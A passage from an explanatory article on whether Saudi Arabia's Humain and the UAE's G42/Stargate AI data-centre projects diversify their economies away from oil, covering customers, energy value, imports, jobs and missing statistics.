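Outside investors would also take part of the profit. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, Hancock reports. Mohammed Soliman, who follows the industry at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, thinks both G42 and Humain want American owners partly to keep their access to chips. If Americans owned most of G42, its output in the UAE would still count towards the country's GDP, which measures what a country produces, but national income, which measures what its residents receive, would rise by less.

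### Who the customers are

Amin says that Humain sells all its capacity before installing it. In 2025 he said that only about 1% of its customers were inside Saudi Arabia, according to *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*, on the aggregator Particle.news. If both statements are right, Humain is an exporter from the start, which is what diversification requires. The American customer for 50 MW would be a good example, but its name and the price are not public.

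Humain has invested in two of the named customers, Luma AI and Elon Musk's xAI. Its own Arabic model, Allam, also uses some of the capacity, and Nexithon Technologies notes that Humain has not disclosed whether it charges itself a market price.

Soliman calls Humain's approach of investing in its customers "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Suppose that Humain invests $100 million in a foreign start-up, which then spends $100 million on computing time from Humain. Humain can report $100 million of sales, but no new money has entered the kingdom. In effect, Humain has exchanged computing time for shares. That could be an excellent trade if the start-up succeeds, but it's a bet on one company and not yet an export industry.

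Nebius, which sells AI cloud computing, is closer to an ordinary customer. It may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the initial capacity, under what Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes as a preliminary framework agreement. A final contract at a commercial price would be better evidence of diversification than Humain's larger deals with companies it partly owns.

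### Selling energy in a more valuable form

Amin's main arguments for building in Saudi Arabia are cheap energy and plenty of land. A critic could say that the kingdom is still selling energy, only now in the form of computing. Peng Xiao, speaking of the UAE, argues that turning energy into computing adds a lot of value. Aluminium exporters make the same argument, since they use cheap electricity to make metal that sells for far more than the fuel.

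A data centre in the UAE that runs on gas power uses fuel the country could otherwise export. An efficient power station burns about 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to generate one kilowatt-hour, so a data centre that draws 1 GW all year would need about 61 trillion Btu. At an assumed price of $10 per million Btu, the UAE could have sold that gas for about $0.6 billion.

The site's sales would be many times larger. But if the site costs $30 billion, as Stargate UAE reportedly does, recovering that over five years would take $6 billion a year. The table shows what Emirati owners would have left, in billions of dollars a year. Income means sales minus all running costs except fuel.

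| Income | Left after paying for the site | Compared with selling the gas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 1.6 worse |
| 6.6 | 0.6 | The same |
| 8 | 2 | 1.4 better |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 better |

The reply to the critic is therefore right if demand is strong. At $8 billion, the country earns over three times what the gas would have brought, from customers whose budgets do not depend on the oil price. At $5 billion, it would have done better to sell the gas and not build the site. The owner also has to buy new chips every few years, whereas an oil well can produce for decades.

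The comparison changes if the electricity does not come from gas. G42 also plans to use nuclear and solar power, and Amin has said that the 100 MW site for Luma would run entirely on renewable energy, according to EnterpriseAM. Using solar power that the country could not otherwise export does not reduce its gas sales, and the only remaining link to oil and gas is the money that pays for the panels.

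### Imported machines and few jobs

The most expensive parts of these data centres come from abroad. When a company in Abu Dhabi installs $20 billion of foreign equipment, statisticians add $20 billion to investment and subtract $20 billion as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Only the local work adds to GDP at that stage. The Riyadh tender suggests that construction accounts for $10 million of the $30 million cost per megawatt. If so, local work is at most about a third of the total, and probably less, because the cooling units and transformers may be imports too.

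Local companies get some of that third. Nexithon Technologies reports that the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems has a contract worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion) for 250 MW of data-centre capacity. Edarat, also Saudi, has a $53 million contract to design and supervise 200 MW of the work. If these companies learn to build AI data centres well, they could sell that skill abroad and keep earning from it even if Humain failed.

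Once a data centre is open, it needs only a small number of technicians, engineers and guards. Even if every 100 MW employed 100 people permanently, which is a generous assumption, Humain's 3 GW would provide 3,000 jobs in a country of more than 35 million people. Hotels or factories would provide far more jobs for the same money.

Mohammed bin Salman might not mind that AI computing employs few people, since he fears Saudi Arabia could run short of workers. But defending the industry this way abandons part of the usual case for diversification, which is that young citizens need jobs outside the government and the oil company. It also makes the benefit depend on how the rest of the economy uses AI.

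### Using AI instead of hosting it

A bank, ministry or hospital that works better because of AI may add more to the economy than the data center that houses the chips. The gain also stays in the country, even if the model is American. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi made agreements with OpenAI on this kind of use in government and business. As of early December, it was too soon for anyone to have measured their effect.

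The federal plan to move half of government operations to AI agents by 2028 has a similar aim. The government says the plan will reduce operating costs and raise productivity, according to EconoTimes. A government that costs less to run needs less oil money, so this would be a kind of diversification even if the UAE sold no AI services abroad. The outcome depends on what the government does with the savings and the staff.

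This argument supports using AI, but it is a weaker reason to build several gigawatts of computing capacity at home. An office in Dubai can use a model that runs in Texas, and most countries will use AI this way. Hosting models domestically helps when the law requires data to stay in the country, when a delay of a fraction of a second matters, or when a government fears that a foreign supplier may cut it off. That fear has some basis, because the United States temporarily blocked access to some models in 2026. None of these needs would fill 5 GW in a country of the UAE's size, so the campus still depends on exports.

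Saudi Arabia's domestic data-centre market has more room to grow than the UAE's. The kingdom has about 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, compared with around 50 in the UAE and the United States, according to an Alvarez & Marsal report that Hancock cites. The consultancy expects demand to come from government bodies required to use cloud services and from rules that keep data in the kingdom. But the state pays many of these customers' bills, and it still gets much of its revenue from oil.

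### What the statistics leave out

Neither government is known to have published an estimate of the AI projects' effect on GDP or jobs, and no independent economist's estimate has been found for either country. Official Saudi figures show more than 56 billion riyals ($15 billion) invested in data centres and digital infrastructure, but not what that investment has produced. In the UAE, the announcements that EconoTimes examined give no figures for commercial returns or foreign demand.

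The projects are probably still too small to show up in national figures. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE cost their share of the $30 billion and earned it back over five years, they would bring in about $1.2 billion a year after running costs, in an economy worth more than $500 billion a year. The same calculation for all 3 GW of Humain's capacity gives $18 billion a year, most of which would pay for imported chips. By comparison, Saudi Arabia exported more than $200 billion of oil in 2024.
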